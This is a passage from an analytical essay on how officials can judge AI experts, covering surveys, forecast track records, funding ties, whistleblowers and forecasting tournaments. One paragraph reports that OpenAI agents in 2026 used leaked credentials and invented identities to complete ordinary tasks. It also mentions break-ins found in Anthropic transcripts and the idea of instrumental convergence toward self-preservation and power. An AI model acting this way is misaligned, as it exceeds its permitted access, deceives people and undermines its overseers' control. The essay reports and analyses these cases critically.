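Response rates were low, so critics could suspect that worried researchers were more likely to take part. In 2023, 57.8 per cent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 per cent, but these respondents made up only about one in 12 of the people who received an invitation. If everyone who ignored the invitation thought the risk was zero, the true median would be zero.

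Grace gives several reasons to think the bias was much smaller than that. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, respondents received $50, and about 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it. If sceptics were avoiding questions about extinction, more of them should have dropped out when they reached them. The strongest evidence is that respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median extinction probability of 5 per cent, so people already very worried about AI can't have produced the result on their own.

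The surveys may still be biased. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69 per cent as likely to respond as the average invitee, so the surveys provide the least evidence about the scientists with the strongest credentials. Open Philanthropy, which considered AI risk serious, paid for the 2023 round. Grace replies that money for such work was easy to find and that much of it went to respondents to reduce bias. The questions and anonymised answers are also public, so sceptics can check them for distortion.

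### Early and late

The surveys' forecasts for human-level AI can't be checked yet, but respondents also predicted when AI would be able to do particular tasks. In February 2023, Levermore (2023) checked the 32 task forecasts from 2016. He counted ten tasks that AI had done, while the researchers' probabilities implied about nine.

Levermore summarised their accuracy with a Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes:

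Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given to each event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80 per cent adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The researchers scored 0.21. Someone who answered 50 per cent to everything would have scored 0.25. Levermore also found that the score would have been worse if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or had expected AI to progress 1.5 times as fast.

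A tougher comparison makes the result look less impressive. Suppose a forecaster knew only that about nine of the 32 tasks would be done by 2023, and gave each the same probability of 9/32, or 28 per cent. With ten tasks done and 22 not, that forecaster would have scored

(10 × 0.72² + 22 × 0.28²) / 32 ≈ 0.22.

The researchers therefore had a good sense of the overall pace, but by this measure their knowledge of which tasks were harder added very little. Levermore rounded many of their probabilities down, which probably made their score somewhat worse.

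Levermore's table shows that the researchers made mistakes in both directions. By early 2023, AI had done four of the eight tasks whose even-odds dates had passed. It had also done six tasks that the researchers did not expect until 2026, including writing simple programs and transcribing speech. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* counted somewhat differently and found six dates too early and six too late. The two counts differ partly because "feasible" is hard to judge. For example, Levermore did not think AI could yet write a high-scoring school essay, while Asterisk praised the researchers for predicting that it would.

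In the following years, the largest mistakes were in the same direction. Each date in this table is the survey year plus the median number of years researchers gave for a 50% chance.

| Task | Forecast made in | Even chance by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | 2019 | Done by February 2023 |
| Beat the best people at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | Late: not done by February 2023 |
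| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2016 | Late 2021 | Late: not done by February 2023 |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 2016 | 2026 | Early: done by February 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2016 | 2051 | Early: done in 2025 |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2016 | 2066 | Early: done by 2026 |

The mathematics forecasts were off by decades. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. That was 26 years earlier than forecast in 2016. Respondents in 2023 had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4, but still didn't expect AI to prove publishable theorems until about 2045.

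The respondents were forecasting their own technology, in a subject many of them had studied. They also made large mistakes in the opposite direction about physical tasks. Robots took longer to fold laundry than the median researcher expected. A legislator who relied on the survey in 2016 would have had a fair idea of how much AI would improve by 2023, but would have prepared for the wrong kind of progress, expecting AI to affect warehouse and laundry workers before mathematicians and programmers.

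Experts continued to underestimate progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that includes AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best AI system of 2026 to solve 14 per cent of the problems in a hard programming test, rising to 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one set of the problems. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

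Such mistakes had not led these experts to expect AGI soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 they gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, their median date was 2050. This is close to the 2047 that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the definitions differ. The experts may be right that the remaining obstacles are harder than mathematics and programming. But in Grace's surveys the median date for human-level AI became 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after moving by only one year in the previous six, so officials should not treat any such date as stable.

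### Does building AI teach people about its dangers?

One explanation for these disagreements is that machine-learning researchers are experts on a different subject. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 per cent, compares them to software developers, who are not necessarily experts on computer security. Most machine-learning researchers work on one branch of AI and have no professional reason to study how a future system might escape control.

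Field tested part of this argument by asking 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students how well they knew various ideas. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to protect itself and to seek power and resources. A system told to prove a theorem, for example, could prove it more easily with extra computers and could not prove it at all if someone switched it off. Of those surveyed, 63 per cent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 per cent "had heard of" it, but in the survey results 21 per cent is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

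People who knew the terms used in AI safety tended to worry more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field infers that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

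The evidence that ignorance is the main cause of scepticism about AI risk is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers. It is also unclear which came first, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers and pick up the terms. Field gave participants a short passage to read, in some cases an argument by Russell, and then asked for their opinions again, but could not show a significant effect. If ignorance were the main cause, even a brief introduction might have changed some minds. People can also understand an idea without knowing its name, and about half of the participants agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced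 AI.

Field's sample also has problems. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people who received the survey answered it. Safety researchers made up 9 per cent of the sample, or about ten people, and most of them came from a single fellowship programme, which also funded the work. They were somewhat less familiar than the others with the more difficult concepts in machine learning, so an official could not have found one group that knew both AI safety and machine learning best.

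Sceptics reply that safety researchers are self-selected believers, a worry Muehlhauser raised in 2014. The surveys by Grace and colleagues partly fit this objection. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median extinction probability of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little. Thinking about the subject may reveal real dangers, or people who are already afraid may think about it more. The paper also gives two figures for those who had thought a lot that cannot both be right. In one table, 71 per cent of them put the probability of extremely bad outcomes above 10 per cent, while in another their median is 5 per cent. Still, self-selection cannot explain why researchers who had thought little about the subject gave a median extinction probability of 5 per cent.

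The Mercatus Center's *AI Experts Aren't Always Right About AI* argues instead that social and political scientists should design the checks and balances for AI. It compares AI researchers with public-health experts during the Covid-19 pandemic, who knew about disease but had no special skill in weighing the economic costs of closing schools. This argument is persuasive about policy, and it fits the dispute over SB 1047, much of which was about law and incentives. It is less persuasive about whether a particular AI system will deceive its operators, which researchers can test in a laboratory.

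The incidents of 2026 partly support both machine-learning researchers and AI safety researchers. In the 2023 survey, 82 per cent of AI authors thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. OpenAI's agents did so in 2026. But the respondents gave less than even odds that any would take actions to attain power. The safety researchers' idea of instrumental convergence comes closer to explaining why models with ordinary assignments used leaked credentials and invented identities to complete them, although those models sought access for a single task, which is far from seeking lasting power. Specialists in AI risk therefore had a useful idea that most people with conventional machine-learning credentials did not know well, but its usefulness in these cases does not show that their estimates of extinction risk were right.

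### The 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports a study of a broader group, 272 experts who gave their opinions in late 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others said. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts included professors, government policymakers, staff of AI safety institutes and people who manage AI risks for banks and other large companies. The organisers therefore treated practical experience as a credential alongside academic standing.

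The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 per cent for 18 of them. Even with practical, affordable precautions, they put it above 10 per cent for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyber attacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

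These numbers are far higher than the 5 per cent in Grace's surveys, but they describe much smaller events. A catastrophe in the Delphi study could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something intangible such as democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005. The figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can raise. In Grace's 2023 survey, for instance, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9 per cent and the median was 5.

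Nor can a reader easily turn the separate figures into an overall risk. If 18 catastrophes each had exactly a 10 per cent chance and were independent, the probability of at least one would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85.

If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10 per cent. The real dependence is somewhere in between, since one cyber attack could count under several headings. The experts' opinions were not independent either. The Delphi method lets people correct each other's mistakes but also encourages them to move towards the group, so 272 similar answers in the last round are weaker evidence than 272 people reaching the same view alone.

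The study has an advantage over most expert warnings because it gave a deadline and a threshold. By the start of 2031 anyone will be able to count deaths and estimate financial losses, although people may still disagree about how much of the damage AI caused and whether democracy or privacy has collapsed.

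## Did an expert's employer or funder go with accuracy?

Officials who could not judge a scientist's research could usually find out who paid for it, but that could be a reason to trust the scientist more or to trust them less. Staff at an AI company see new systems before anyone else does, which is a reason to trust them more than a professor. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months its employees knew something about the pace of progress that outside experts could only guess. Many of them also held a stake in OpenAI that gained value as the public grew more excited about AI, which is a reason to trust them less.

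However, the head start was only seven months, which helps someone forecast next year's products but is little help in forecasting 2040. A company clearly gains when people overrate its products and overlook their faults, but it is harder to say whether it gains when people fear extinction from AI.

### Statements from inside and outside

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
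| September 2016 | John Zimmer, president of the taxi-app company Lyft | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Wrong |
| May 2020 | Gwern Branwen, an independent writer | Language models will keep gaining abilities as developers scale them up | Largely right |
| March 2021 | Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, half of them from Google | Language models will repeat biases in their training data and mislead people with fluent text | Right |
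| November 2022 | Meta | Its Galactica model can summarise academic papers and write encyclopedia articles | Wrong: it invented facts, and Meta withdrew the demonstration after three days |
| January 2023 | Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University | AI will not get A grades on five out of six of his exams before 2029 | Almost certainly wrong: GPT-4 got an A on one within three months |
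| August 2023 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | In two or three years, an hour's talk with a model could be like talking to a well-educated person | Right |

Bender and Gebru's paper came from both inside and outside companies that build or sell AI, so this count excludes it. The other five statements, plus the earlier ones whose outcome is reasonably clear, include seven from insiders and seven from outsiders. The insiders were right twice, with Amodei's forecast and the 2016 paper on flawed objectives, most of whose authors worked at Google or OpenAI. They were wrong about GPT-2, radiologists (Hinton worked part-time for Google in 2016), the limits of text-only models, Lyft's cars and Galactica. The outsiders were also right twice, about police face recognition and scaling. Russell and Britain's cyber security agency were partly right, and Marcus, Caplan and the World Economic Forum were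 wrong.

Even if these were random samples, two right answers out of seven would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 8 to 64 per cent. They are far from random, because people tend to remember bold or embarrassing statements. A comparison this small cannot show whether insiders were more or less accurate than outsiders.

The individual cases are more informative than the totals. Zimmer and Amodei both gave forecasts that made their companies look good, but Amodei's company was training the models he described. Zimmer's company, Lyft, depended on other companies for self-driving cars, so he had an insider's financial interest without much of an insider's knowledge. An official could have asked each of them what he had seen that outsiders had not.

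Companies were least reliable about faults in their own products. In January 2019 Deb Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported that Amazon's face-analysis software misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women 31 per cent of the time. Amazon called the findings misleading and fairly pointed out that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face to a name. But in June 2020 it suspended police use of its face recognition.

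Employers can also stop their experts from speaking. In late 2020, Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper on language models or remove the Google authors' names, arguing that it ignored relevant research. She resisted and lost her job, though Google said she had resigned. An official who asked Google for its view of language models in 2021 would not have heard from her. Her warning proved right by late 2023, as lawyers had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

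Still, some evidence exists only inside companies. No one outside Anthropic could have searched its transcripts for break-ins, or rerun its models and found that the company's first, more flattering explanation was wrong.

### Did companies use fear to shape the rules?

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Andrew Ng and Martin Casado told the Senate that large AI companies or their allies were spreading fear of distant dangers, and that this fear would lead to rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. This is true of the companies only if their warnings served their interests, the rules they proposed would have hurt rivals more than themselves, and they tried to get those rules passed.

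The warnings about AI began before there were large commercial interests to protect. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. A sincere belief like this can later become commercially useful, but commercial interest alone doesn't explain who held it. Meta had billions of dollars at stake in AI, and its chief scientist ridiculed the same fears. Russell even suspected that money had led guests at the Senate forum to put the risk at zero.

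Whether the proposed rules would have hurt rivals depends on which companies they covered. If every AI company had to pay $2 million a year for safety audits, a start-up earning $10 million would lose 20 per cent of its revenue, while a company earning $2 billion would lose 0.1 per cent. But the licences Altman proposed to the Senate in May 2023 were only for models above a threshold of capability, and he asked senators not to burden smaller companies. SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. The rivals these proposals could have hurt most were other large companies, particularly those like Meta that let anyone download their models.

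The licensing idea also had support from people with no stake in OpenAI. *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (Mittelsteadt, 2023) reports that within ten days of the hearing, Pennsylvania legislators introduced a bill to study Altman's proposal. Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of OpenAI, had called for a powerful AI regulator at the same hearing.

The argument that AI companies wanted strict rules to shut out rivals is weakest on what the companies lobbied for. In May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, and withdrew the threat two days later. TIME reported that June that OpenAI had privately urged European officials to soften the law, arguing that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 it asked the White House for relief from state AI laws. In May 2025, two years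 after proposing licences, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". A company trying to shut out rivals would have supported at least one of these measures.

Anthropic behaved differently. It asked California to weaken SB 1047, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including Anthropic, and so gives smaller rivals an advantage.

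Some critics made almost the opposite accusation, that companies talked about distant risks to avoid rules on the harm their products were already doing. This accusation fits OpenAI's conduct better, since the company called for regulation in general and resisted most specific proposals. But that conduct doesn't show that the warnings were false, and a company could resist rules on bias without mentioning extinction.

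Mittelsteadt suggests a simpler reason for the companies' influence: officials felt they knew too little and deferred to anyone with technical knowledge. His best example has little to do with money. Congress set up a task force to consider whether the government should provide computing power to AI researchers who could not afford it, and required all 12 members to be technical experts. Their 104-page report was mostly about how to build and run the service, with two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt argues that a lack of computing power seldom keeps researchers out of the field, which economists on the task force might have noticed. Mittelsteadt himself works at the Mercatus Center, a research institute that favours free markets and has received money from the Koch family's foundations.

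### The people who left

Former employees have inside knowledge and no longer draw a salary from the company, but for years OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it and threatened to cancel the shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million. After the news site Vox exposed the practice in May, Altman apologised and the company dropped the threat.

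On 4 June 2024, 13 people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, one worked at Google DeepMind and one had previously worked there. Six, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, stayed anonymous. The signatories wrote that companies had substantial non-public information about their systems' abilities and the quality of their safeguards, but only weak obligations to share it. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had a hotline for concerns.

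In September the Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from four former insiders. William Saunders, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI for three years, testified that AGI might arrive in as little as three years. He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's security controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Helen Toner said outsiders failed to grasp how seriously the companies took the goal of building AGI. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, focused more on harms AI was already causing.

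Saunders's statement about security was the most useful kind of inside evidence because it concerned facts he had observed and an investigator could check. The *New York Times* had already reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and that the company did not tell the public. That report makes poor security more plausible but doesn't confirm the weakness Saunders described. His statement about AGI was only a well-informed forecast, and the three years he gave end in September 2027.

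Departures can also mislead. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, left Anthropic two months before he would have received his shares, and warned that the companies' race could be disastrous. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon had held these fears before he joined any AI company. Goertzel runs AGI projects of his own, so he has an interest in discrediting the warning, but the logic is sound. A warning from a former employee is evidence that they saw something alarming to the extent that this ratio is above one:

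P(leaves and warns | what they saw was alarming) / P(leaves and warns | it was not).

The ratio may be close to one for someone who arrived certain of disaster, but it could be large for someone who arrived unconcerned. Kokotajlo had worked on AI risk before joining OpenAI, so officials could learn more from what he reported about the company than from his worry. The money he risked shows that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right.

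### Horizon's fellows

Philanthropic money raised similar suspicions. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) reports in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Schumer's three co-hosts at the AI forums, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics told Politico that the fellows belonged to a network pushing Washington to focus on long-term risks rather than on rules that would restrain technology companies now.

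The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the programme. It trained fellows part-time for about ten weeks, introduced them to possible hosts and paid most of them $105,000 a year. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had worked at OpenAI for a few months as a contractor. When the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) put the criticisms to him, he replied that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had always been hands-off, that fellows and hosts set their own agenda, and that Horizon refused money from donors who wanted particular policies. He added that some former company employees were quite critical of what they had seen there.

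This is a better answer to the charge that a funder gives fellows orders than to the charge of selection, because a funder doesn't need to instruct fellows if the people who apply already share its concerns. But Horizon's fellows did not all agree. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found that some had published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI, and counted nine fellows in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

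The senators' later decisions suggest that the fellows had limited influence. Three of the four offices that chose the guests for the "doomsday" forum had fellows, yet the offices invited Ng and Casado to argue against the fear of extinction. In May 2024 the same senators published a plan for AI policy, and its most prominent recommendation was to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI research and development. The fellows may have improved details that outsiders never noticed, but they did not make Congress concentrate on catastrophe, if that was their purpose.

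Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. Their lobbying covered many subjects besides AI, and a fellow inside an office may have more influence per dollar than a lobbyist outside it. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and others had also helped fund six AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

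### RAND and the executive order

Later that month, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advises the US government, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. The order made developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Open Philanthropy had given RAND $5.5 million that April (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*) and another $10.5 million in October, the month Biden signed the order (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*). RAND's president, Jason Matheny, could spend both gifts at his discretion, so the funder was backing his judgment more than any particular study.

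RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Politico that the institute exists to do research and share it with policymakers, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). The dispute was mainly about how much RAND had contributed to the order. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny that RAND had played down its role by describing it as initial recommendations for some provisions, whereas Politico described "substantial" written drafts. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made in testimony six weeks before Biden signed it. The overlap is good evidence of influence, though RAND and the White House may have got some of the ideas from the same people.

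The letter is less reliable about money and people. It calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It describes Matheny as a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but he had left the trust the previous December to avoid conflicts of interest. Open Philanthropy did have a financial link to Anthropic through Moskovitz, who was a major investor in the company's first funding round in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

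RAND published some work that did not support its donor's fears. In January 2024 it released an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. Access to a model made no statistically significant difference to how workable the plans were. A RAND scientist also argued in *Scientific American* ("Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?") that it would be hard for AI to exterminate humanity. Neither publication proves that RAND was free of influence, because a donor can also affect which questions researchers ask.

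By 2026 critics were attacking effective altruism from opposite directions. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, describes the Trump administration's accusation that effective altruists were spreading "doom" about AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains that the movement is too close to AI companies. Williams has a point about incentives, because Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that Redwood Research, whose contractor helped investigate OpenAI's agents, depends on a $36 million grant from the renamed Open Philanthropy. Stan adds that future funding for such work depends on AI companies' stock market listings. Yet the investigation produced an unflattering account of OpenAI.

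### A community that shares its sources

Political scientists call a network like this an epistemic community, meaning recognised experts who share beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the term to the whole field of AI, from researchers at Google to campaigners against autonomous weapons. Belfield, who worked at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, listed five conditions under which such a community persuades governments: the issue is uncertain and prominent, the experts have access to decision-makers, they can offer respected data on a technical problem, they arrive early, and they are credible and more united than their opponents. None of the five requires the experts to be right, so influence is poor evidence of accuracy. The subject has since become more politicised, as Belfield expected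 it might.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, used the term more narrowly, for people whose ideas came from effective altruism and the study of existential risk. They argued that the community's online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforced one another. They imagined a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence* and debates AI on the forums, then takes a job building language models to reduce the danger and reads safety research posted on the same forums. When such people end up in companies, universities and government, officials may hear the same argument from several institutions and think each reached it separately.

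The study describes well how people come to share a belief, but most scientific fields also recruit students and award prizes, and an idea's origin does not make it false. Prizes did not always reward agreement, since most winners of Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest argued for lower risk or later AGI. A stronger criticism concerns how ideas are checked. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths, as well as its problems, by building their own institutions.

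Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for one of those strengths in ten papers on making AI systems behave as intended. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. When a researcher finds no cases in n papers, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval that Navaie used is

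1.96² / (n + 1.96²),

which for ten papers is 27.8 per cent. Independent checks could therefore be present in up to about a quarter of such papers, provided the ten were typical. Navaie coded them alone, and a paper cannot cite a replication that someone publishes later, so the true figure could be higher than the pilot suggests.

### Did this crowd out work on present harms?

Researchers of discrimination, surveillance and labour conditions complained that talk of extinction took attention from people whom AI was already hurting. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) traces how policymakers changed what they meant by "safety". In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, it covered independent audits and protection from bias. After ChatGPT, the word became central to policy and people disputed its meaning. Some institutions did narrow their work, as with the international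 safety report in 2026. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the new name and the emphasis on crime and national security suggest that worries about extinction were not the main reason.

Elsewhere, present harms and catastrophic risks did not obviously draw attention away from each other. Biden's executive order dealt with discrimination and workers' rights as well as dangerous models. Two days after he signed it, ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, much of it on present harms. Only about a tenth of the places at Schumer's forums were for the session on catastrophe.

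Two political scientists at the University of Zurich, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, directly tested the charge that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms, in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about existential risk worried more about catastrophe, but no less about bias or misinformation. This is good evidence about public concern, since people can worry about several risks at once. It is weaker evidence about a committee's timetable or a grant budget, because an hour or a dollar spent on one subject can't be spent on another.

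Both camps also suffered a setback in March 2025, when new instructions to scientists working with the American AI Safety Institute, issued under the Trump administration, removed references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and called for more emphasis on reducing "ideological bias".

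## Did a forecasting record go with accuracy?

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts of the Cold War disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, asks what the word "expert" can mean if experts differ that much about something so important. Tetlock responded by collecting and scoring experts' predictions for about two decades. He found that on average the experts failed to beat simple rules such as extending the recent trend.

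Some people forecast much more accurately than average. From 2011, IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers put probabilities on questions about world events. Most of the people now called superforecasters finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one of its years, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Others qualified later through a public forecasting website. A few people will come top of any large contest by luck, but they should do no better than average the following year. Murphy and colleagues cite research that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions.

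A forecasting record looks like the best of Goldman's five tests because it measures the skill an official wants to use, and the official can check it without understanding the subject.

### Who chose an adviser this way?

There appears to be no well-documented case before 2025 of a government or funder choosing an AI adviser because of a measured forecasting record. The rules for the EU's expert group, the US National Security Commission on AI and the UN's advisory body did not mention past predictions. Jason Matheny comes closest to an exception because he managed IARPA, the agency behind a forecasting tournament, but that is different from having scored well in one himself.

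Officials also had few forecasting records to check. Most AI researchers had never entered a forecasting tournament, and most people with good scores had earned them by predicting elections, wars and economic statistics. Funders came closest to judging experts by their records when they paid for forecasts. Open Philanthropy funded much of the research on AI forecasting, but it didn't use forecasting records to choose its own technical advisers.

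Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, suggested another reason in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said policymakers find it harder to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online than on analysts who can explain what drives the outcome. Government agencies use weather and economic forecasts because they understand how forecasters produce them, but Karger had not yet seen them use crowd forecasts without good explanations. Their reluctance is understandable, since a probability alone gives a minister little idea of what to do. But officials who insist on a good explanation are again judging experts by their arguments rather than their forecasting records.

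### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist and one of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI's papers for Open Philanthropy, ran an early test of whether skilled forecasters could predict AI progress. In August 2021 his research group set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Two of the benchmarks became well known. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions ranging from school to postgraduate level. Of the other two, one tested whether AI could recognise images altered to fool it, and the other tested whether it could understand short videos. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes.

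The best system in 2021 scored 6.9 per cent on MATH. The forecasters expected 12.7 per cent by June 2022, but the result was 50.3 per cent, as Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU they expected 57 per cent and the result was 68 per cent. Each forecaster had assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores, and both results fell in the far tail of the combined forecast. Progress was somewhat faster than they had expected on video and somewhat slower on the altered images.

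Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express, which may have made the misses look worse. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he picked for its good track record and its interest in AI. This is a rare early example of somebody choosing AI forecasters by their results, although he wanted a forecast and not an adviser. Samotsvety worked without the software limits, but it gave only about a one in four chance that the MATH score in 2026 would be higher than the score AI reached in June 2022.

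Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, but he could not check because no researchers had registered predictions. His own group had created MATH, and he had been surprised when the forecasters predicted a score above 50 per cent by 2025, which he thought was too high. At least one person had told the group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

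In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. This time the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself about level with the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. He placed AI experts from a separate 2022 tournament next, then that tournament's superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters last. The ranking relies on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts against the others. The tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to use newer Metaculus forecasts in place of results that did not exist yet.

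He attributed the experts' improvement to the way they gave their forecasts. His poor opinion of them in 2022 had come from "informal hallway conversations", whereas the later forecasts were written numbers with a little money at stake. An official who hears a scientist's offhand estimate at a hearing is probably getting something closer to a hallway remark than to a written forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

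From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, both superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments. The organisers hoped that combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill would produce an agreed estimate of the danger from each source.

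The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay forecasters for being right about extinction. It offered prizes for persuasive written reasoning and for accuracy on questions with early deadlines. For later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and earned more the closer they got.

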